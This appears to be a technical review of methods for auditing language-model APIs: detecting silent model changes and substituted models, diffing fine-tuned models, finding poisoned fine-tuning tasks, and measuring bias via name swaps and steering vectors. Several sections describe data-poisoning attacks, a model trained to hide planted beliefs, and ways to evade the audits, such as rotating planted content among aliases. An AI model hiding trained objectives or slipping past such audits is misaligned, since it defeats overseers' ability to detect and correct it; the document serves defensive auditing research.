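This also makes border inputs easy to find. B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three tries have a 75% chance of producing both. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues calculate that three tries per prompt find border inputs with the fewest requests, unless more than three-quarters of prompts are border inputs.

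The monitoring method collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, where two tokens tie as the most likely answer, and then three new answers to each at every check. After a change to the model, one of the tied tokens usually wins every time. Three identical answers to one input are weak evidence of a change, since an even tie produces them a quarter of the time. But if the model hasn't changed, the chance of three identical answers on all five inputs is only about one in a thousand.

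On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 on a similar budget, even at temperature zero, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's price covers a complete test every hour. Running a complete ten-request test every hour with logprob tracking would cost about $1.40 a year instead of $0.14, which is close to B3IT's price.

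To see how common border inputs are, the researchers tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 inexpensive endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% if they paid for reasoning tokens where necessary. The search failed completely for gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock because the API hid the model's reasoning, which contains its first output tokens.

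They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set of 93 for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

A user can detect small changes cheaply without log-probabilities, and the text-only method, B3IT, probably works on more OpenRouter endpoints than methods that need them. Log-probabilities are still more convenient because they work with any prompt, whereas B3IT needs border inputs, which have to be found separately for each model. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so the user has to search again after a large change. B3IT also requires an API that lets the user set a very low temperature.

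### Is it the model the provider advertises?

A provider may never have served the advertised model. If the endpoint is stable, comparing its current outputs with earlier ones won't reveal this, so the auditor needs outside evidence of how the real model behaves. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect a cheaper substitute, most often a quantized version of the advertised model.

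| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to distinguish the two models' text | 49–52% accuracy on quantized models, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | reveals the model family but not its size or precision; a system prompt can make it lie |
| Model Equality Testing | power falls to about 5%, the false alarm rate, when a fifth of answers come from the substitute |
| Compare benchmark scores | quantized models score about the same as the originals |
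| Compare greedy answers with a local copy | exact matches fail even when the model is supposed to be the same |
| Compare log-probabilities with a local copy | strongest signal, but values vary with hardware and software |

For closed models, the auditor has no local copy to compare with. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. A secure area of the processor certifies which program and weights are running, so the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the API provider. Trusted hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% in their test with 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to install it.

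An auditor with a copy of an open-weight model can compute log-probabilities locally, even if the provider's API returns only text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one way to use them. As *DiFR* (2025) summarises it, the auditor gets one answer per prompt from the API and about 100 from the local copy, then checks where the API's answer ranks under the local model's probabilities. If the API's answers and the local ones come from the same distribution, every rank should be equally likely.

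Honest providers can fail tests like these because they choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore sets its alarm threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the advertised model. With thresholds calibrated this way and 200 requests, the rank test and Model Equality Testing never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to the main substitute model. API-TAIL's own method finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that are still very improbable under the advertised model.

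API-TAIL detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-positive rate was at most 7% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. Its detection rate was zero in one of the other three settings, where the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

For closed models, the reference can be the developer's official API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models five questions that call for an arbitrary choice, such as picking a random number, 50 times each. They compared how often each answer came back from the reseller and from the official API. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller used a single model for every request, either the real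 one or one of 15 others. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, excluding the cost of collecting the reference answers.

Substitution by resellers seems common. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test designed to identify the model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution but not proof. They also warn that an endpoint that passes the test can change later.

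### What an alarm leaves open

New weights, a different system prompt or a software update can all trigger the same alarm. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration alone could make the real model fail their test. On one endpoint that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored, the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

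An infrastructure problem can still matter greatly to users. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that bugs in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company found them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The size of the difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and found that distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. An auditor who gets an alarm therefore has to repeat the original assessment to find out whether its conclusions still hold.

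## Can logits show what fine-tuning has taught a model?

Logits can often show which subjects a model's fine-tuning covered, even on unrelated text. The auditor queries the fine-tuned model and the model it started from, and looks for the tokens whose scores rose most. For a model with 52 planted biases, these tokens pointed to the subjects of about a third of the biases. The researchers did not test the method on the short lists of log-probabilities that APIs return. A related method for finding poisoned training data needs only five log-probabilities per position.

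### What the text can miss

The obvious way to find out what fine-tuning changed is to compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave both models 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, and grouped and summarised those differences. This method found that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice and much shorter answers (68 tokens on average instead of 496).

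The same procedure failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The model makes this assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them.

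Fine-tuning can also raise a token's logit without making the token likely enough to appear in the text. *Diff Mining* compared Qwen3 1.7B before and after fine-tuning on false facts about baking cakes, using 30,000 positions in ordinary web text. The logit for "cake" was higher after fine-tuning at 29,862 of them, and the average change was 2.94. If the other logits stayed the same, a rise of 2.94 would multiply the odds of "cake" by e²·⁹⁴ ≈ 19. A probability of one in a million at some point in a news article would become about 19 in a million, and it would still take about 50,000 samples from that point to expect to see "cake" once.

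### Counting the tokens that gain most

Diff Mining starts from the difference between the two models' logits for token v after the same text x:

Δᵥ(x) = zᵥ(x, fine-tuned) − zᵥ(x, original)

With the recommended settings, the auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts and lists the 100 tokens with the largest Δ at each of the 30,000 positions. The auditor then counts how often each token appears in these lists and keeps the 100 most frequent. Using log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same lists. Averaging each token's Δ instead of counting gave noisy results or none.

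The hardest test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its makers had also trained it to hide these beliefs. If logit changes were random and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, any given token would appear on the list at 0.1% of positions. "AI" appeared at 60.6%, and several other tokens matched individual beliefs.

| Token | Share of positions | Planted belief |
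|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic | 11.5% | They like to see the atomic number after the name of a chemical element |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| math | 8.9% | They like answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |

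*Diff Mining* reports tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The researchers had the list of beliefs when they made the matches, and an auditor without it would learn little from a token like "math". Even "chocolate" only suggests a subject, and the auditor would still have to question the model to find out what it does with chocolate.

The top tokens also depend on the text the models read. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and "color" was the top token on multilingual text. On school mathematics problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which fits a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Neither word is among the top tokens for English web text. Some lists are misleading. For a model trained never to say "smile", the top tokens included "selfies" and "emojis" but not "smile". Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data often boosted pornographic terms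 unrelated to the planted facts.

A model may have learned about several subjects, and a single list mixes them together. To separate them, the auditor can put the differences in a table M with one row per position and one column per token, keep only the largest positive values in each row, and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as a product of two much smaller tables:

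M ≈ P T

Each row of T is a topic, meaning a list of weighted tokens, and each row of P gives the strength of every topic at one position. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to each other. The auditor chooses the number of topics. When this was five for a model fine-tuned on cake baking and comments in Python code, one topic was about baking, in English and Chinese, and another was about code, with a stray "Cake" in it. A third was almost entirely fragments of capitalised words, which came from headings in the training documents. The other two mostly grouped tokens by form, such as lower-case word endings.

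### Comparison with hidden states

The main rival method uses hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls it the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The auditor runs both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference between their middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens. The logit lens turns this average into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a last-layer state. Patchscope does so by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens. The auditor can also use the average as a steering vector, which makes the fine-tuned model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

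Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had the broad subject right, and higher grades required details.

| Agent's evidence | Questions it could put to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
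| ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Text only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These models were easy to audit because nearly all their fine-tuning data had something in common. Minder and colleagues suggest that a model can then lower its loss by representing the subject whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the average difference with the original model's values. Predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data and, for two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average score was above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

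*Diff Mining*, whose co-authors include Minder and Dumas, compares the two methods on the cake-baking models, which were trained with zero to two parts of ordinary text for each part of fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and the GPT-5 agent earned higher grades with Diff Mining's token list than with ADL's. However, the comparison covered only versions of one small model, and it used the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

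The result compares two methods and doesn't show that logits contain more information than hidden states. Anyone with the weights can also compute the logits and run Diff Mining. Diff Mining's advantage probably comes from the order of the steps. ADL averages over texts first, which favours changes that point the same way almost everywhere. Diff Mining handles each position separately and then counts, so it can pick up a token like "Kotlin" that stands out at only one position in seven.

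Better tools may make hidden states easier to read. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other reconstructs the state from the description. It applies these pairs to the differences in hidden states between original models and versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For most of the fine-tuned models, the descriptions named the word. On models fine-tuned on harmful advice, the approach did better than a text-only baseline but not as well as the best existing methods.

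### With only the top log-probabilities

A list of 20 log-probabilities would leave out many of the tokens that Diff Mining depends on. In a news article, a token with a probability of 19 in a million is unlikely to be among the top 20. *Diff Mining* suggests estimating the missing values and sampling many completions of the same text, but tests neither idea.

Kempf and colleagues did try comparing models with 20 log-probabilities, using a different calculation. They fed the same answers to two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position:

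KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p and q are the two models' next-token distributions. They divided this by the sum of the distributions' entropies, which measure uncertainty, to find places where the models disagree and are not simply unsure. They then sampled 20 continuations from each model at the places with the highest scores. The differences were mostly in formatting. For example, one release began an equation with two dollar signs and the other with one.

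The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so differences like these count for more. A token that rises from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 to the sum, while "cake" rising from 1 to 19 in a million adds about 0.00006. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a top-20 list could reveal a hidden objective. The two releases may also have differed mainly in style. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between them.

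### Finding a poisoned task

Five log-probabilities are enough for Localize-and-Detect because its first stage only has to find where the model's predictions have changed. Sun and colleagues designed it for an attack in which someone slips a few bad examples into the fine-tuning data for one task. For example, the model might then mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse. The attack uses no special trigger word, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the planted content.

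The auditor starts with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The original model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt, and both models then read the prompt and this continuation. At every position of the continuation, the auditor computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the original model and 0.4 and 0.6 in the fine-tuned one, the divergence is 0.086. The auditor averages the divergence for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

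The second stage uses only text. The auditor samples up to 90 answers per task from each model and looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to any of the three tasks, the auditor reports poisoning. In one case, "guatemala" appeared in 87% of the answers.

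Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task.

| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First stage puts the target task in the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Second stage detects the poisoning if told the target task | 64 | 49 |
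| Full audit names the target task | 56 | 45 |

The full audit also flagged one of 30 clean models, because "make sure" kept recurring in its dialogue summaries. The first stage ranked the target task first for only 12 of the poisoned models. In the others, harmless fine-tuning had changed the predictions more on one or two other tasks.

A text-only auditor could skip the first stage and search all 141 tasks for recurring strings. Ranking tasks by these strings alone put the target task in the top three for 77 models, slightly more than ranking by logits did. But the search took about 31 times as much computing time and, at the same threshold, flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. It identified the right task for only 16 poisoned models, compared with 55 for the two-stage method on the same answers. Nearly all the wrong reports named the same dialogue-summarisation task, which was part of the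 harmless training data and had been left off the shortlist when tasks were ranked by logits. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

The first stage put the target task in the top three for 76 models when it used five log-probabilities per model and one extra value for the combined probability of all other tokens. This was about the same as with full distributions. When Sun and colleagues dropped the extra value and rescaled the five probabilities to sum to one, the number fell to 65. This method doesn't depend on rare tokens, as Diff Mining does, but it requires an API that returns log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies.

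### Why hidden states did not improve the search

Sun and colleagues also tried using white-box access to find the target task. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over all positions for each task, then measured the angle between the two models' averages. They did the same with the output of the last attention layer. The table shows how often each signal ranked the target task in the top three on the same 705 prompts.

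| Signal | Compared with the original model | Compared with clean fine-tuned models too |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 66 of 108 | not tested |
| Attention outputs | 29 of 108 | 108 of 108 |
| Hidden states | 25 of 108 | 108 of 108 |

The hidden states did worse even though the model computes its next-token probabilities from them. A likely reason is that harmless fine-tuning also moves hidden states, and the angle counts all movement equally. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix removes any movement that doesn't affect the logits.

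Averaging the hidden states before comparing them could also make opposite changes cancel out, but this can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller test on three poisoned models, Sun and colleagues compared hidden states position by position in every layer, and the target tasks still ranked lower than they did by next-token probabilities (15th, 25th and 66th, compared with 3rd, 10th and 37th).

Clean fine-tuned models provide a baseline for how much harmless fine-tuning moves the hidden states. Suppose it moves them by about 5 units on one task and 1 unit on another, and poisoning adds 2 units on the second task. The total change is still larger on the first task, at 5 units against 3, but subtracting the baseline leaves about 2 units on the poisoned task and almost none on the other.

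This remedy is hard to use in practice because it requires a clean model fine-tuned on the target task, and the auditor doesn't know which task that is. It also doesn't separate poisoning from ordinary training. In three pairs of models, the attention signal with clean references ranked the target task first both for the poisoned model and for a clean model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Even a perfect first stage would add at most eight models to the 56 that the audit already gets right, because the second stage detects only 64 even when given the target task.

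These experiments used simple distances between hidden states, and a probe trained for the purpose might do better.

### What the auditor needs

Diff Mining and Localize-and-Detect both need the original model, which is usually easy to get when the fine-tuned model is based on an open-weight one. A provider of a closed model may offer only the fine-tuned version, which leaves the auditor with methods that examine a single model. The original and fine-tuned models must also share a tokenizer, so that each logit refers to the same token in both, and must be given the same text. If a provider silently adds a system prompt to only one of them, the prompt's effects could look like those of fine-tuning.

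To be detected, the change must also show up on the text or tasks the auditor tries. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list of 141, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Rewording the task instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker.

More varied training data can also hide the target. With harmless examples from 20 tasks, the audit identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models. With 40 tasks it identified 2, and with 100 only 1, although most of the attacks still worked. Keeping ten tasks on the shortlist instead of three raised the number to 8 in both cases. But for the models trained on 20 tasks, the longer shortlist lowered the number to 6 and led the audit to flag one of three clean models. An auditor who doesn't know how varied the training data was can't tell which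 length to choose.

An attacker who knows the method can also avoid it. One attack rotated the planted content among five aliases. More than 60% of the answers contained one of them, but no single alias reached the threshold, so the audit missed the planted content.

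## Does deeper access change what a bias audit finds?

Deeper access can change both the size and the direction of the bias an audit finds, but so can a different set of prompts. When researchers swapped "male" for "female" in loan applications, Llama 3.1 8B's probability of predicting bad credit fell by 0.7 percentage points. Shifting the model's internal representation of gender changed it by about 5 points. A second text-based test, which used strongly gendered first names, found a gap of 4.3 points. Internal tests show how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, but auditors need further evidence to show that one group gets worse decisions.

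### Swapping names in the text

Someone with text-only access can run an input-swap audit by comparing the model's decisions on versions of a résumé or loan application that differ only in a name or a word such as "female". Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending out résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

An audit's results can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview job candidates. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, Black and White candidates had almost equal interview rates. They then added details about a real employer, Meta, including a description of its culture from its careers page. This produced gaps of 6–9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and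 Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning did not reveal the gap. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

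Swap audits also need a control, because some models react to almost any change. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job advert. They then changed the name of each top-five candidate to suggest a different gender or race. On average, 46% of these candidates dropped out of the top five.

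Changes that had nothing to do with demographics, such as using another name from the same group, adding ten typos or removing line breaks, sometimes moved the rankings about as much as using a name from a different group. An auditor who tried only names from different groups could mistake this general instability for severe discrimination. Seshadri and colleagues did find that some groups ranked highest more often than others, but the favoured group depended on the model. Among the top 10% of résumés, White men were most often the largest group with Mistral's model, while White women were with Cohere's.

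### Shifts too small to change a decision

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for one loan applicant and 0.95 for an otherwise identical applicant from another group. With greedy decoding, the model answers "Yes" to both, so a text-only audit finds no difference. With sampling, an auditor needs about 220 answers per applicant for the difference to be twice its standard error, but with access to log-probabilities, one query per applicant is enough.

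In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used this approach on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a loan, a visa or parole, where "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Using each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they computed the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Their discrimination score is the average difference in log-odds between a group and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. They estimated it with a regression that lets the effect vary between questions, but subtracting the averages gave almost the same results. For the two loan applicants, the log-odds are 2.20 and 2.94, a difference of about 0.75.

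Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The gender and race effects were much smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

A discrimination score doesn't show how many decisions would change. A score of 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996. If the system samples its answers, the first shift changes far more decisions than the second.

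Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used token probabilities to study bias that appears without any mention of race. They took tweets in African American English and translations into Standardized American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt like "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next token. One can summarise the difference for a trait x as the average over all pairs of

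log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standardized American English)]

A positive value means the model associates the trait more strongly with African American English. The traits most strongly associated with that dialect were mostly negative. When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits.

Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the defendant's statement was the only evidence. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 convicted 68.7% of defendants whose statements were in African American English and 62.1% of the others. For defendants already found guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with statements in African American English and 22.8% of the others. OpenAI's API often did not return the probabilities of all the words the researchers needed, so they modified their method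 for some of the GPT-4 experiments.

A later study confirms that probabilities can reveal differences that the answers don't show. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Llama 3.1 8B often gave both versions of a tweet similar intelligence ratings, but its log-probabilities favoured low ratings more for the African American English version.

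Changing the prompt also affected the measured bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rated both versions side by side instead of separately, the average size of the bias rose by 52%. The increase was not consistent across other Llama models. Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating the dialect generally left the bias as large or made it larger, which they present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, not a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid negative statements about the group without changing how the models treat the dialect.

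### Moving gender inside the model

Names, jobs and hobbies can all suggest a person's gender to a model, and no list of word swaps covers every such cue. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) therefore changes the model's hidden states instead of the text.

They first build a steering vector for gender. They run the model on sentences that vary in their association with women and men, and give each sentence a disparity score, the difference between the model's probabilities for the feminine and masculine concepts. They subtract the average hidden state of neutral sentences from the hidden state of every other sentence, weight each result by its sentence's disparity score, and take the difference between the feminine and masculine averages. This gives one vector per layer. They use a separate set of sentences to choose the layer and scale the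 vector.

For race, they use texts in African American English and in the mainstream English that many white Americans speak. The resulting vector represents race only to the extent that the model links race with dialect.

The auditor then gives the model a loan application with the gender removed or set to "unknown". The hidden state h may still contain some gender information from other details. The method measures this component and removes it before adding a chosen amount of the steering vector:

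ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here h₀ is the average state for neutral sentences, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, and v is the same vector scaled to match the model's range of disparity scores. The steering coefficient λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The method makes this change at every token position in the chosen layer, and the later layers run as usual.

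Suppose h = (2, −1), h₀ = (0.5, 0), v̂ = (1, 0) and v = (2, 0). Then ρ = 1.5, and removing the gender component leaves (0.5, −1). Suppose also that the later layers give "Bad" credit a probability of σ(−0.1 × the first coordinate).

| λ | Hidden state | Probability of "Bad" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1.5, −1) | 0.537 |
| 0 | (0.5, −1) | 0.488 |
| 1 | (2.5, −1) | 0.438 |

The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these probabilities, averaged over all applications. In this example it is about −0.05, or −5 percentage points per unit of λ. The auditor decides in advance how close to zero the score must be for the model to pass. The model's output can still depend on gender when the score is near zero, for example if the probability rises equally towards both ends or if opposite effects cancel out across applications.

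The steering score is a slope, so −5 points means a total change of about −10 points between the masculine and feminine ends. A swap audit reports the difference between two groups. The two scores are therefore only roughly comparable, and a larger steering score doesn't by itself mean that the swap audit missed something.

### What steering found in four decision tasks

Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with text-based tests on four simulated tasks.

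| Task | Input | Output measured | Text-based comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial | A defendant's statement, with no other evidence | Rates of conviction and death sentences | Dialect of the statement |
| Credit scoring | 1,000 profiles of German loan applicants | Probability of "Bad" rather than "Good" | "Female" or "male" |
| Admissions | Grades, activities, recommendation letters, first name | Probability of "Yes" | First name |
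| Medical | Exam questions about a patient | Probability of the correct answer | Patient's gender or ethnicity |

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, along with models adapted for law, finance and medicine. It calls the text-based tests black-box, but all except the judicial one use label-token probabilities. For the other three tasks, the comparison therefore shows what steering adds to log-probabilities rather than to text alone.

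The table shows the gender results for credit scoring in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women. The second steering vector comes from texts that people wrote about their own identity or a different one.

| Model | "Female" or "male" in profile | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
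| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B (finance) | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

(For Qwen, another table in the paper swaps the values −1.30 and −1.78.)

The last column comes from a check on whether steering predicts anything about real text. Cyberey and colleagues removed the gender label, added first names and grouped the names by the share of US babies with that name who were girls. Llama's gap was 0.54 points with all names except the most ambiguous, and 4.26 with names given almost entirely to one sex. For the finance model, the gap was in the same direction with names as with steering, but in the opposite direction with explicit labels. The steering vector seems to represent gender reasonably well, since how closely it matched each name correlated with the share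 of girls at 0.70–0.82.

These results support the steering audit, but they also show that an auditor with log-probabilities could have found most of Llama's gap by choosing better names. Steering is useful here because it can suggest that an initial swap test was too weak.

A further check looked for side effects. Cyberey and colleagues used the first-order Sobol' index, which measures the share of variation in the predictions that a single input variable explains:

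Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Steering left the influence of other variables almost unchanged. Across the models, it changed the indices of the main variables by at most 0.01, while explicit gender labels changed them by at most 0.02 and names by at most 0.07. For Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any gender information, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with names. Names may also suggest a person's age, class or ethnicity, so the gap for strongly gendered names may not be due to gender alone.

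The conviction results are harder to reconcile. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants or speakers of African American English.

| Model | Dialect of statement | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
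| Saul 7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues point out that the two steering vectors always agree on direction, while the text tests vary widely. But for the three general models, both text tests give the opposite direction from steering. Agreement between the two vectors doesn't show that steering predicts how these models would treat a real defendant. For Saul, the two steering scores also differ fourfold, probably because the vectors come from different layers and have different scales.

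One possible explanation is that the tests measure different things. Cyberey and colleagues found that models often associated a text with a racial group other than the one in its label. Steering would then measure the effect of the model's own concept of race on a conviction, rather than the effect of the dialect people actually use. Stating a defendant's race may also trigger habits of avoiding discrimination that the model learned in training.

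Steering found little bias on the admissions and medical tasks, where most scores were below one point for both methods. It can also find less bias than a text test. When the prompt stated applicants' race, Qwen's acceptance probability was 3.2 points higher for Black applicants, while the two steering scores were 0.9 and 0.1.

### States that no text produces

Steering may also put a model into a state that no real application would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of changing hidden states all produced states measurably different from those that occur naturally. One of the three, like steering, used the difference between two average states.

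Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and all natural states lie within 2 units of (0, 0). Both (2, 0) and (0, 2) are possible. If a researcher combines the first number of (2, 0) with the second number of (0, 2), the result is (2, 2), which is outside the natural range. A later neuron that responds only when the two numbers sum to more than 3 would never respond to a natural state, because the sum for natural states never exceeds 2.83. It would respond to (2, 2), where the sum is 4, and the researcher might then attribute the neuron's effect to gender.

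Such changes can be harmless, which Grant and colleagues define as having no effect on the later computation that the researcher is studying. Cyberey and colleagues also limit λ to a range based on real sentences. This keeps the gender component at a plausible size, but its combination with the rest of the state may still be unnatural. The Sobol' indices don't rule this out, because they only show that other variables keep their usual influence.

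*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a control that could help. After changing hidden states in Gemma 3, the researchers compared the size of the shift with natural variation and repeated the change at the next token position. The shifts were similar at both positions, but only one strongly affected the model's stated confidence, so general disruption was unlikely to explain the effect. A bias audit could move the states equally far in directions unrelated to gender. If the predictions changed just as much, the sensitivity score would be weak evidence of sensitivity to gender in particular. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers another option, which is to move states along the curved surface where natural ones lie instead of in a straight line.

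Removing a concept can provide better evidence than adding it, because the auditor can check whether this shrinks an existing gap on ordinary inputs. Karvonen and Marks used short synthetic prompts to find race and gender directions, then neutralised them while models processed real résumés. This greatly reduced the gap between candidates linked to historically Black colleges and those linked to mostly white ones, which suggests the directions had influenced those decisions.

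### From probability gaps to selection gaps

Even a real difference in probabilities may not match the difference in who gets a job. Suppose an employer can interview two of six candidates and picks the two with the highest scores.

| Group | Scores | Average | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.73 | 0.90 | 2 |

The average gap is zero, but group B gets both interviews. If everyone in group A instead scored 0.901 and everyone in group B 0.900, group A would get both interviews, though the average gap would be only 0.001.

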